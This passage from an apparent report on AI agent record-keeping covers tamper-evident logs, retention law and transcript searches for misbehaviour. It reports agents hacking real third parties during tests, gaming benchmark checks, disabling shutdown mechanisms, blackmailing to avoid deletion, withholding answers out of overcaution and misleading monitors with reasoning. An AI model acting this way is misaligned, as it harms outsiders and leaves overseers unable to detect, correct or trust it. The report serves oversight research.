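Outside a test environment, the second record can come from a system that the action has to pass through. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three external e-mails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The second record reveals the discrepancy, but explaining it takes further evidence. Zhao and colleagues recommend that organizations name a second writer for every type of consequential action and routinely compare the two records.

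The main log and the second record don't protect against an operator that controls both. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log, to which entries can only be added, still requires trust in the operator that runs it. Signed records require this trust too. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) acknowledges in *NovaFabric* that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. A party independent of the operator should therefore receive a copy of the log, or at least its latest hash, as the system writes the log.

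The problem is hardest for companies that run their own models. A business that rents a model can compare its logs with the provider's, and Dai and colleagues found that the provider's stored copy of every call matched their ledger exactly. An AI developer is its own provider, so it has no such outside copy. Sending hashes to an outsider would stop it from rewriting its logs later, but not from omitting something when the logs are first written. Often the only independent evidence of what its agents did will be in the logs of the websites and companies they dealt with, and there would be none for an agent that never left the developer's own network.

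### Designs from 2026

Several groups published designs for tamper-evident agent logs in 2026. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank log protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They report measurements from Aegis, a system that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps signed, hash-chained records of its decisions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, instead describe a log that is meant to show who approved a model, what data went into it and when it went into service. *Right to History* (2026) records agents' actions in a Merkle log, the kind of log that already protects website certificates.

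| Design | What it protects | Measured cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Each action, in hash chains and Merkle trees with published roots | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Leaves out the chain of thought, and can't detect events that never reach it |
| Aegis (Nian and colleagues) | Each tool call and the decision to allow or block it | 8.3 milliseconds per call, including the check | Often can't trace an action back through several agents |
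| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | A whole run, with a signature, an outside time-stamp and a Merkle log | At most 61.6 requests per second in a test with 314 machines | Captured about 65% of the evidence its test scenarios called for |
| Audit trails (Ojewale and colleagues) | Training, approval and deployment of models | Described as modest | Doesn't cover an agent's individual actions |

Both times are medians. The 48 microseconds covers only recording one event, which takes 20 microseconds with a plain log on the same computer. The Aegis figure also includes a network request and a scan for dangerous content. Both delays are trivial compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that Nian and colleagues say a model typically takes to respond.

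Publishing hashes is also cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues put theirs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no one party can rewrite it. Publishing a root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The fee depends on the number of roots, not on how many events each one covers. Combining all of a developer's agents' logs into one tree and publishing a root every minute on the low-cost network would cost about $1,200 a year at the same rates.

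A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties can't agree on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a time-stamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already agreed on an auditor. A developer that works with an outside evaluator could just send the evaluator the latest root every few minutes.

Agent Flight Recorder excludes chains of thought because they vary between models and raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and because contracts may forbid logging them. This is a serious drawback for later review, since reviewers often need the reasoning to tell a mistake from misconduct. A developer could add the hash of each chain of thought to the protected log and keep the text in restricted storage.

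Few organizations seem to be using these protections yet. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of 11 commercial and open-source tools for tracing agents' activity and found none that made its stored records tamper-evident. Expense is unlikely to be the main reason why so few use them, since the measured costs are low.

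Hashing a record doesn't preserve it. If an operator loses a transcript and nobody else has a copy, the published root still shows that the log existed, but nobody can recover the text from it.

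## How long to keep records and who may read them

Operators often have good reasons to delete records. Conversations with customers can contain medical details, passwords and business secrets, and deleting the logs prevents them from being stolen later. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally lets an organization keep identifiable personal data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. Re-examining the data with tools that don't exist yet may be hard to defend as such a purpose. Storage cost is a weaker reason to delete, at least for text, which takes up little space.

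Later review is a reason to keep records, because nobody knows in advance which ones reviewers will need. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, its July 2026 review would have missed the incident from April. That review came three months after the incident, but reviewers who need a stronger trusted model, or a working method for reading a model's internal states, may have to wait years.

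### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has record-keeping rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing (Annex III) and those in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I). Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Both duties cover only logs under that party's control, and other law, especially data-protection law, can override them.

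These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amendment that sets the starting dates at December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

Article 12 also requires less logging than a later reviewer would want. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but the article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Logs from those systems must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention chains of thought or a model's full inputs.

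Six months is short even for the Act's own enforcement. The amendment gives the AI Office, a European Commission body that supervises some AI systems directly, five years from an infringement to impose a penalty. By then a company may have lawfully deleted the logs that would have proved the infringement. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but the order can't restore data already deleted.

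Some US states require longer retention, mostly of other kinds of records.

| Rule | Who has to keep records | What they have to keep, and for how long | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs, at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California employment regulations | Employers | Employment records, including automated-decision data, at least four years | October 2025 |
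| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers | Records needed to show compliance, at least three years | January 2027, unless litigation delays it |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest AI models | The unredacted content of safety documents they published with redactions, five years | January 2027 |

The California rule is the only one of the four already in effect, and it comes closest to what a later reviewer needs. It covers the data from automated decisions themselves, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Colorado's three-year duty, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, covers only records that demonstrate compliance. The Colorado law replaced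 one that xAI had challenged in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the case could delay the new law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended.

New York narrowed its record-keeping rule before it took effect. The version signed in December 2025 required large developers to keep their safety protocols, with a record of every revision, for as long as a model was deployed plus five years, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to keep information for five years only if they redact it from their published documents. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes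 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

None of these rules clearly requires an AI developer to keep the transcripts of agents that work on its own code and experiments, though those agents may be in the best position to do lasting damage.

### What OpenAI keeps

OpenAI's published retention periods are mostly much shorter than the legal ones. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), when a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, the company removes it from its systems within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. For businesses that use its models through its programming interface (API), OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. Some of these customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the text.

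Conversations that users don't delete can be kept much longer. Data Privacy + Cybersecurity Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI had kept "tens of billions" of chat logs in the ordinary course of business. How long a conversation is kept therefore depends mainly on the customer's choices and very little on how much harm the model could have done in it. OpenAI may keep a request for a soup recipe for years but have no transcript from an agent with access to a company's payment system. A business that uses the API in a high-risk system will need its own logs to meet the EU's six-month minimum.

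These periods apply to customers' data. OpenAI's policy sets no retention period for the transcripts of its own internal agents, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

In 2025 a court made OpenAI suspend its deletion policy. The New York Times had sued the company in late 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The Times and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence, including those from conversations users had deleted.

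In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but she asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the conversations users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do this without a court order. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice, even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

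OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. She refused three days later but left the company free to ask again. At a hearing on May 27, she told OpenAI that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). She also clarified that the order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations. It covered the free version, most paid subscriptions, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement.

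OpenAI then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its June 3 filing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), it argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified such a broad order. Stein rejected the challenge on June 26. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he reasoned that the court could infer that some users delete conversations because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

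Stein's point applies to later review in general. If users choose which logs to delete, those with something to hide will probably delete more, and the remaining logs will make misuse look rarer than it was.

The two sides settled the preservation question by an agreement that Wang approved on October 9, 2025. According to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025), OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended as of September 26. The company still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving data from certain accounts. In an update on October 22, OpenAI wrote that it still held limited user data from April to September 2025. Only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data, and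 only to meet legal obligations.

The publishers obtained other conversations in a separate dispute. In January 2026 the court upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the logs dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted and temporary chats. They therefore could not have included any conversations that OpenAI had preserved under the May order.

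### Sealing logs instead of deleting them

Another proposal is to encrypt old logs and put the key out of everyone's reach for now. One way is to split the key among organizations that agree not to combine their parts, or to hide the parts in places such as random spots on the ocean floor. Another is to make recovering the key require a computation too large for anyone to carry out today, such as one that takes thousands of times the energy humanity produces in a decade. A future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might be able to do it.

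Sealing was originally meant to protect the AI's interests. For a chatbot whose memory is limited to one conversation, discarding the log might be equivalent to dying. If the log survived, a benevolent future AI could use it to continue that existence or merge the memories into another mind. Knowing this might also give future systems less reason to misbehave. It is very uncertain whether deleting a log harms a model at all, but a sealed archive could help later reviewers either way.

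**Lost keys.** If five organizations each hold a part of the key and all five parts are needed, losing one part destroys the archive. A standard technique called Shamir's secret sharing avoids this by letting any chosen number of holders recover the key. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to find it. The archive's owner picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line

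y = 7 + 4x

The holders receive the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, the key. A line through just one of the points could cross that axis at any value, so a single holder learns nothing about the key. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. To require three holders instead of two, they use a curve with an x² term.

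**Colluding holders.** Making a key harder to lose also makes it easier to misuse. Suppose a key is split among five holders, each with a 10% chance of losing its part and a separate 10% chance of being willing to open the archive early. If all five parts are needed, the chance of losing the archive is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the chance that all five would collude is 0.001%. If any three parts are enough, each risk is about 0.9%. In practice the holders won't be independent. A single court order or intruder might reach several of them, so they should be in different countries and use different software.

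If records are sealed with encryption that can be broken only by a long computation, no one holds a full key that could be obtained by bribe or subpoena, but it is hard to predict how long the seal will last. The designer sets the difficulty by withholding part of the key. Each withheld bit doubles the number of possibilities, so ten more bits make the search about 1,000 times longer. Computers that use a thousandth of the energy per step would offset those ten bits, and a mathematical flaw in the encryption could remove the protection entirely. The seal might also last too long. Computing power could become more valuable as AI systems find better uses for it, and a future AI might decide not to spend it on decrypting old chat logs. One reply is that an AI willing to keep humans alive, which is also an inefficient use of resources, would probably decrypt the logs too, unless the designers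 had made the seal far too strong.

A computational seal doesn't suit later review, because a reviewer in five years couldn't open it either. A split key is more practical, though nobody can search an encrypted archive in the ordinary way to decide which logs to open. The operator could leave a short index unsealed, listing times, tools used and any warnings from live monitoring. It could also give each log its own key, so that the key holders could open one log without exposing the rest.

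People who delete a conversation expect it to be gone, and a sealed copy breaks that expectation even if nobody reads it. OpenAI objected to the court order for this reason, even though it kept the preserved data locked away. An operator could seal only the conversations of users who consent beforehand. But that wouldn't cover the friends, patients and colleagues whom users write about, and nobody can know what a reader decades from now will be able to infer from the text. Sealing records of a developer's own agents is much easier to justify than sealing the public's conversations.

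### Keeping less and controlling access

The simplest option for operators is to keep different records for different lengths of time. Transcripts of internal agents, and of agents that can move money, change security settings or train other models, are worth keeping longest because they may be useful for years and usually contain less about the private lives of outsiders. Operators can delete casual conversations much sooner.

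An operator also needs a way to stop deletion when something looks wrong. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. A pause saves only records that haven't already been deleted, so the normal retention period should be longer than problems usually take to surface.

An operator can redact names, addresses and similar details and keep the rest of a transcript, but those details may be the evidence. If an agent e-mailed a file to the wrong person and the operator has blacked out the intended and actual addresses, a reviewer can't see the mistake. Replacing each address with a consistent label, such as "Person 17", would still show that the addresses differ. Even with labels, the transcript is no longer the exact text the model received, so rerunning the model on it may give a different result. Redaction can also miss personal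 details, and Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed them from the 20 million logs.

When an operator has to delete the content, it can keep the hash and add an entry giving the date and reason for the deletion. A reviewer can then still verify the rest of the log, and can check whether a copy of the missing text held by a customer or another company is genuine. However, someone may be able to work out a short entry from a plain hash by trying every possibility. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tries 10 million a second would find the one behind a hash in under 17 minutes. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this, provided the operator destroys its copy of the number along with the content. Anyone who keeps a copy of the text for later checking has to keep the number too.

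The operator has to decide who can open the records that remain readable. Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers must regularly send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The office must take reasonable precautions to restrict these summaries to authorized staff, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. A developer could apply similar limits to its archive by letting named reviewers read transcripts on its premises, recording every file they open, and requiring a second person's approval for the most sensitive files. AI reviewers need such limits too, since they can also leak what they read.

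Access rules can also be too tight for the review to be useful. *When Chats Become Evidence* points out that if one side controls the search tools, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete. In the Hugging Face investigation, the first transcripts were selected by keyword and missed most of the agents' message-board activity. Outside reviewers should be able to run their own searches, even if they can't take the transcripts away.

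In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, the technologist Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes testing whether an archive is usable before anyone urgently needs it. Staff pick a recent case that an AI system influenced and try to reconstruct it from the records within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. They have to show what the system received and produced, which version and instructions were in use, who reviewed the result, and what changed afterward. Sensitive details can be summarized or kept behind access controls, as long as an independent reviewer can trace and verify the evidence. To prepare for later review, an operator could run the same drill on a case from several years ago, which would also reveal expired keys, unreadable file formats and unnoticed deletions.

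## Searching the records for misbehavior and error

Nobody can read a large archive in full. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) reports that testing an agent on a single task can take 100 million to 1 billion tokens. Reviewers therefore search in stages. They define what counts as a case, list every place where records are held, and run a filter that uses little compute over all of them. A model then reads what the filter flags, and people read what the model flags.

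The definition needs testing against real transcripts. In the hacking test described in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, researchers had a model sort transcripts into four degrees of refusal. It chose the right category for 99% of 400 labeled samples. But when they read the results, they noticed that some models had given up, claiming that the task was impossible or that the test computer was faulty. They rewrote the definition to count this as an indirect refusal.

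A filter should flag too much rather than too little, because later stages can discard a false alarm but never receive a transcript that the filter dropped. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, took this approach with its model reviewers. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers that, for example, flag any use of the internet, and then narrowing the criteria.

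The model that reads the flagged transcripts needs written criteria, with examples of what does and doesn't count. *Seven simple steps* also recommends making the model cite the passage behind each finding, because models sometimes report things that are clearly not in the transcript. Citations also save time for people checking the findings. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns a long run into a navigable report of the agent's activities, with links to the original transcript.

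### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic's July 2026 review covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a simulated machine. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular, had left the connection open. In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When Anthropic published its report, it had reached two of the three affected organizations,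 and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Before this, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare, since a random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

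In the July review, Anthropic relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it was eager to disclose what it found. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August, while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR, and found a fourth incident in it. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. The model then broke into a third party's machine and used a password it found there to take control as an administrator.

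The search never covered the January transcript, so a more careful reader would not have helped. One safeguard is to compare the list of records with an independent count, such as the number of requests the company's models have served. If the models answered a billion requests and the archive accounts for only 900 million, some records are missing or stored somewhere else.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and others from many tests unrelated to hacking, reinforcement learning environments, and subagents, which carry out parts of a task for another agent. Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which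 Claude then reviewed. One person working full time would have needed about 770 years to review them at ten minutes each.

The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is reassuring, but the sample is small. A search that catches only 47% of cases would still find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The first stage looked only for internet access, so the search would have missed an agent that sabotaged code without going online.

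The result also depends on the severity threshold Anthropic chose. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four less serious kinds of behavior. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. They don't contradict the September result, but they show that less serious things had also gone wrong.

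### When the reasoning misleads the search

Anthropic also tested whether its existing system for monitoring transcripts after the fact would have caught the three July incidents. In the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, probably too few to raise an alarm. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

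Keeping the reasoning in the transcript sometimes helps. The monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model's reasoning identified the harm it was doing. A search that reads each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have a better chance of catching both kinds of case, but would take roughly twice the compute.

Asking models whether they misbehaved is not a good substitute for searching the records. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) looked at hacking tests in which models had broken the rules or gone outside the permitted scope. When questioned afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often hadn't mentioned the cheating in their chains of thought, so a filter that searches the reasoning for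 admissions of cheating would miss many cases.

### Recall and false alarms

Every stage of a search loses some real cases. Suppose Anthropic's 481 million transcripts contained 100 real cases, the filter caught 90% of them, and the model reviewer recognized 80% of those it read. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless transcripts. The transcript counts in the first two rows below are Anthropic's, and all the other numbers are invented.

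| Stage | Transcripts remaining | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 481,000,000 | 100 |
| After the cheap filter | 9,200,000 | 90 |
| After the model reviewer | about 9,270 | 72 |

If the two stages miss cases independently, the combined recall is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Recall could be as high as 80% if they tend to miss the same cases, and it falls to 70% if they always miss different ones.

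When two reviewers read the same transcripts, a case can count as found if either one flags it. If their recalls are 90% and 80% and their misses are independent, together they would find 98% of cases. If the weaker reviewer finds nothing that the stronger one missed, they would find only 90%. A second reviewer is therefore most useful when it misses different cases from the first.

The number of false alarms determines how much work is left for people. In the example, the model reviewer wrongly flags only one harmless transcript in 1,000, yet fewer than 1% of the transcripts it sends to people are real cases. Reading all 9,270 flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about nine months.

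People who have read hundreds of false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic had this problem with a different search, in which automated monitors looked for flaws in its training environments. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### What a clean sample can show

Reviewers can check a search by reading some transcripts at random, including ones that the filter did not flag. But a sample with no cases in it says less than it may seem to. If 0.1% of transcripts were real cases, the chance that 3,000 random ones would include none is

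0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If reviewers find no cases in a sample of 3,000 transcripts, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. Among 481 million transcripts, there could still be as many as about 481,000 cases. To bring that limit down to 100, reviewers would have to read about 14 million transcripts and find no cases.

This also assumes that the reader recognizes every case. For low rates, a good approximation is

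sample size ≈ 3 ÷ (rate to rule out × reader's recall)

Mohl and colleagues planned their study of flawed AI tests in a similar way. They calculated that ruling out a rate of 5% or more would take about 75 clean transcripts if people with 80% recall read them, or about 120 if a model with 50% recall did.

Measuring recall is harder, because it requires a set of known cases. Mohl and colleagues estimate that about 100 confirmed cases are enough for a usable figure. At the rate at which Anthropic's July review found cases, someone would have to read around 2.4 million transcripts to collect that many.

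An easier method is to mix artificial cases into the archive and count how many the search finds. Mohl and colleagues found so few natural examples while developing their reviewers that they altered some test tasks to produce the flaws they were looking for. They did not use these artificial cases to measure final performance. That was sensible, because planted cases reflect what their designers had in mind, and a search may do much worse on misbehavior nobody has thought of.

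### What reviewers have found in test transcripts

Most published searches concern *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. A model appears more capable than it is if it cheats on a benchmark, and less capable if it fails because of a broken tool.

In late 2025, CAISI published a search of old logs it had collected for other purposes. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three models read each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, the agent's score, and information about the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in a finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted findings with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

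On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the search found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed the automatic checks on five tasks without fixing the bug. In one, it disabled the line of code that reported the error.

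In CAISI's third benchmark, CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to attack a server through a particular known flaw. Five models found ways to produce the required effect without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for example, was supposed to send a specially crafted request to trap the server in an endless loop, but it sent floods of random data until the server stopped responding.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer, and none succeeded. The totals depend heavily on whether a failed guess counts as cheating. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases.

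The UK institute found cheating more often. Its automated monitor labeled both whole runs and individual actions, and the institute tested it on cheating that people had already identified. All five models in the study tried to cheat, over 475 runs per model, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute treats its figures as minimums because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The figures include failed attempts, so they are not directly comparable with CAISI's counts of successful cheating.

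UK AISI also worked with the company Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, free software for searching transcripts. Users write *scanners*, each of which looks for one thing and returns a result such as yes or no, a category or a count. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected it is being tested, and attempts to use tools that aren't available. The software can process thousands of transcripts in parallel.

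For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs. They used Docent, another tool for searching transcripts with a language model, to examine the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Others, working as airline booking assistants, charged flights to the wrong credit card.

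The search also revealed errors that the models didn't cause. On the airline benchmark, the software around one agent had leaked test data to it, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded those results after paying for the runs. The instructions for another benchmark were not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld correct answers because they were uncertain whether they had enough evidence.

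Wynne and Ududec of UK AISI found a similar problem in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), which covers 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 hacking tasks. Mohl and colleagues report that one of these models submitted a refusal as its answer on about 30% of its tasks. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have counted these refusals as failed attempts.

### How accurate the model reviewers are

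Model reviewers do well on simple questions, such as whether an agent refused a task, but much worse on questions that require knowing how the task was meant to work. Mohl and colleagues built Inspect Scout scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw and compared their results with human judgments of 742 transcripts. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound transcripts that the scanner flagged.

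| Flaw | GPT-5.4: recall / false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.6: recall / false alarms | Flagged by either: recall / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70% / 16% | 42% / 5% | 75% / 20% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% / 3% | 45% / 11% | 61% / 13% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% / 14% | 44% / 6% | 93% / 17% |
| A tool was broken | 74% / 11% | 17% / 8% | 78% / 17% |

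Adding a second model helped most where neither did well alone. It helped less with visible answers, where the two models tended to miss the same cases. If their misses had been independent, their combined recall would have been about 83%, but it was 75%. Many of these estimates are very uncertain because there were few real cases. For broken tools, the combined recall could be anywhere from 45% to 100%.

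Missing context caused many of the false alarms. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, for example, the scanners reported missing software packages as a fault, though installing them was part of the task. CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions to compare with. They also raised fewer false alarms after CAISI rewrote its instructions to agents to make the rules clear.

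The human judgments are not a perfect standard either. Mohl and colleagues let their graders see the scanners' results, which may have increased agreement between the two. *Seven simple steps* recommends hiding the results from graders for this reason. But people reading without help can miss things in long transcripts, and the scanners pointed out some real flaws that the graders would have had trouble finding alone.

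False-alarm rates this high are tolerable in a study of a few hundred transcripts, but they would make it impractical to search an archive the size of Anthropic's. If a reviewer with a 17% false-alarm rate had read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, it would have sent people more than 1.5 million harmless ones. A search of that size needs much stricter reviewers or additional stages, and both reduce recall.

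### When to search again

A past search covers only the question its designers asked, using the reviewers and records they had. There are three good reasons to repeat an old search.

Developers and researchers sometimes search old logs after learning of a new type of incident. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic's July review. After SWE-bench users discovered that agents could find future bug fixes in a project's saved history, other researchers reviewed the benchmark's published logs to see how much this had affected its rankings.

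The first sign of a new type of misbehavior may come from outside the transcripts. On July 28, 2026, security monitoring at UK AISI detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute then examined 122 attempts at two hacking challenges and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes.

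A search for a new type of incident usually has to start again with the whole archive. Anthropic's filter set aside about 472 million transcripts because they showed no sign of internet access. If the company later wanted to look for sabotaged code, it could not assume those transcripts were harmless.

If the definition and the filter haven't changed, a better model can start with the transcripts that the filter already flagged. In Anthropic's case, this would reduce the reading by 98%, though it would not recover anything the filter had missed. *Seven simple steps* advises testing the whole setup again whenever the model changes, because models interpret the same criteria differently. CAISI keeps the labels from its human checks for later tests. People can then start with the transcripts on which the old and new reviewers disagree.

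When reviewers find a store of records that was missing from their list, searching only that store is enough to fill the gap, and this is how Anthropic found the January incident. But one missing store is reason to suspect others, so the reviewers should also check the whole list again. If they can't explain why the store was left off, they have little reason to believe that the rest of the list is complete.

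## Establishing why a system acted as it did

A search can find a bad action without showing why the model took it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make the program run faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should prevent a repeat. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and its developer will need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

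A harmful action is a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm. If the system knew it was violating the user's intent, the action is knowing misconduct, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls misalignment. Both definitions depend on what the system knew, which a transcript doesn't record directly.

### Innocent explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which closer study of worrying behavior turned up a benign explanation. In one, testers planted fake defamatory material about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's web search results, and the model made up different results. This looked like deception, but the model took the material for an outsider's attack, and it had been trained to ignore such attacks.

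In another case, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced this to confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The behavior disappeared when the researchers clarified that the shutdown instruction took priority.

Some explanations are only partial. Hopman and colleagues studied tests in which models blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. When the researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%, which is still high for a model without that instruction.

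People can also disagree about which explanations are benign. One list of benign explanations includes the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risks. But in September 2026, Anthropic cited reckless actions by the same model as an earlier instance of misalignment.

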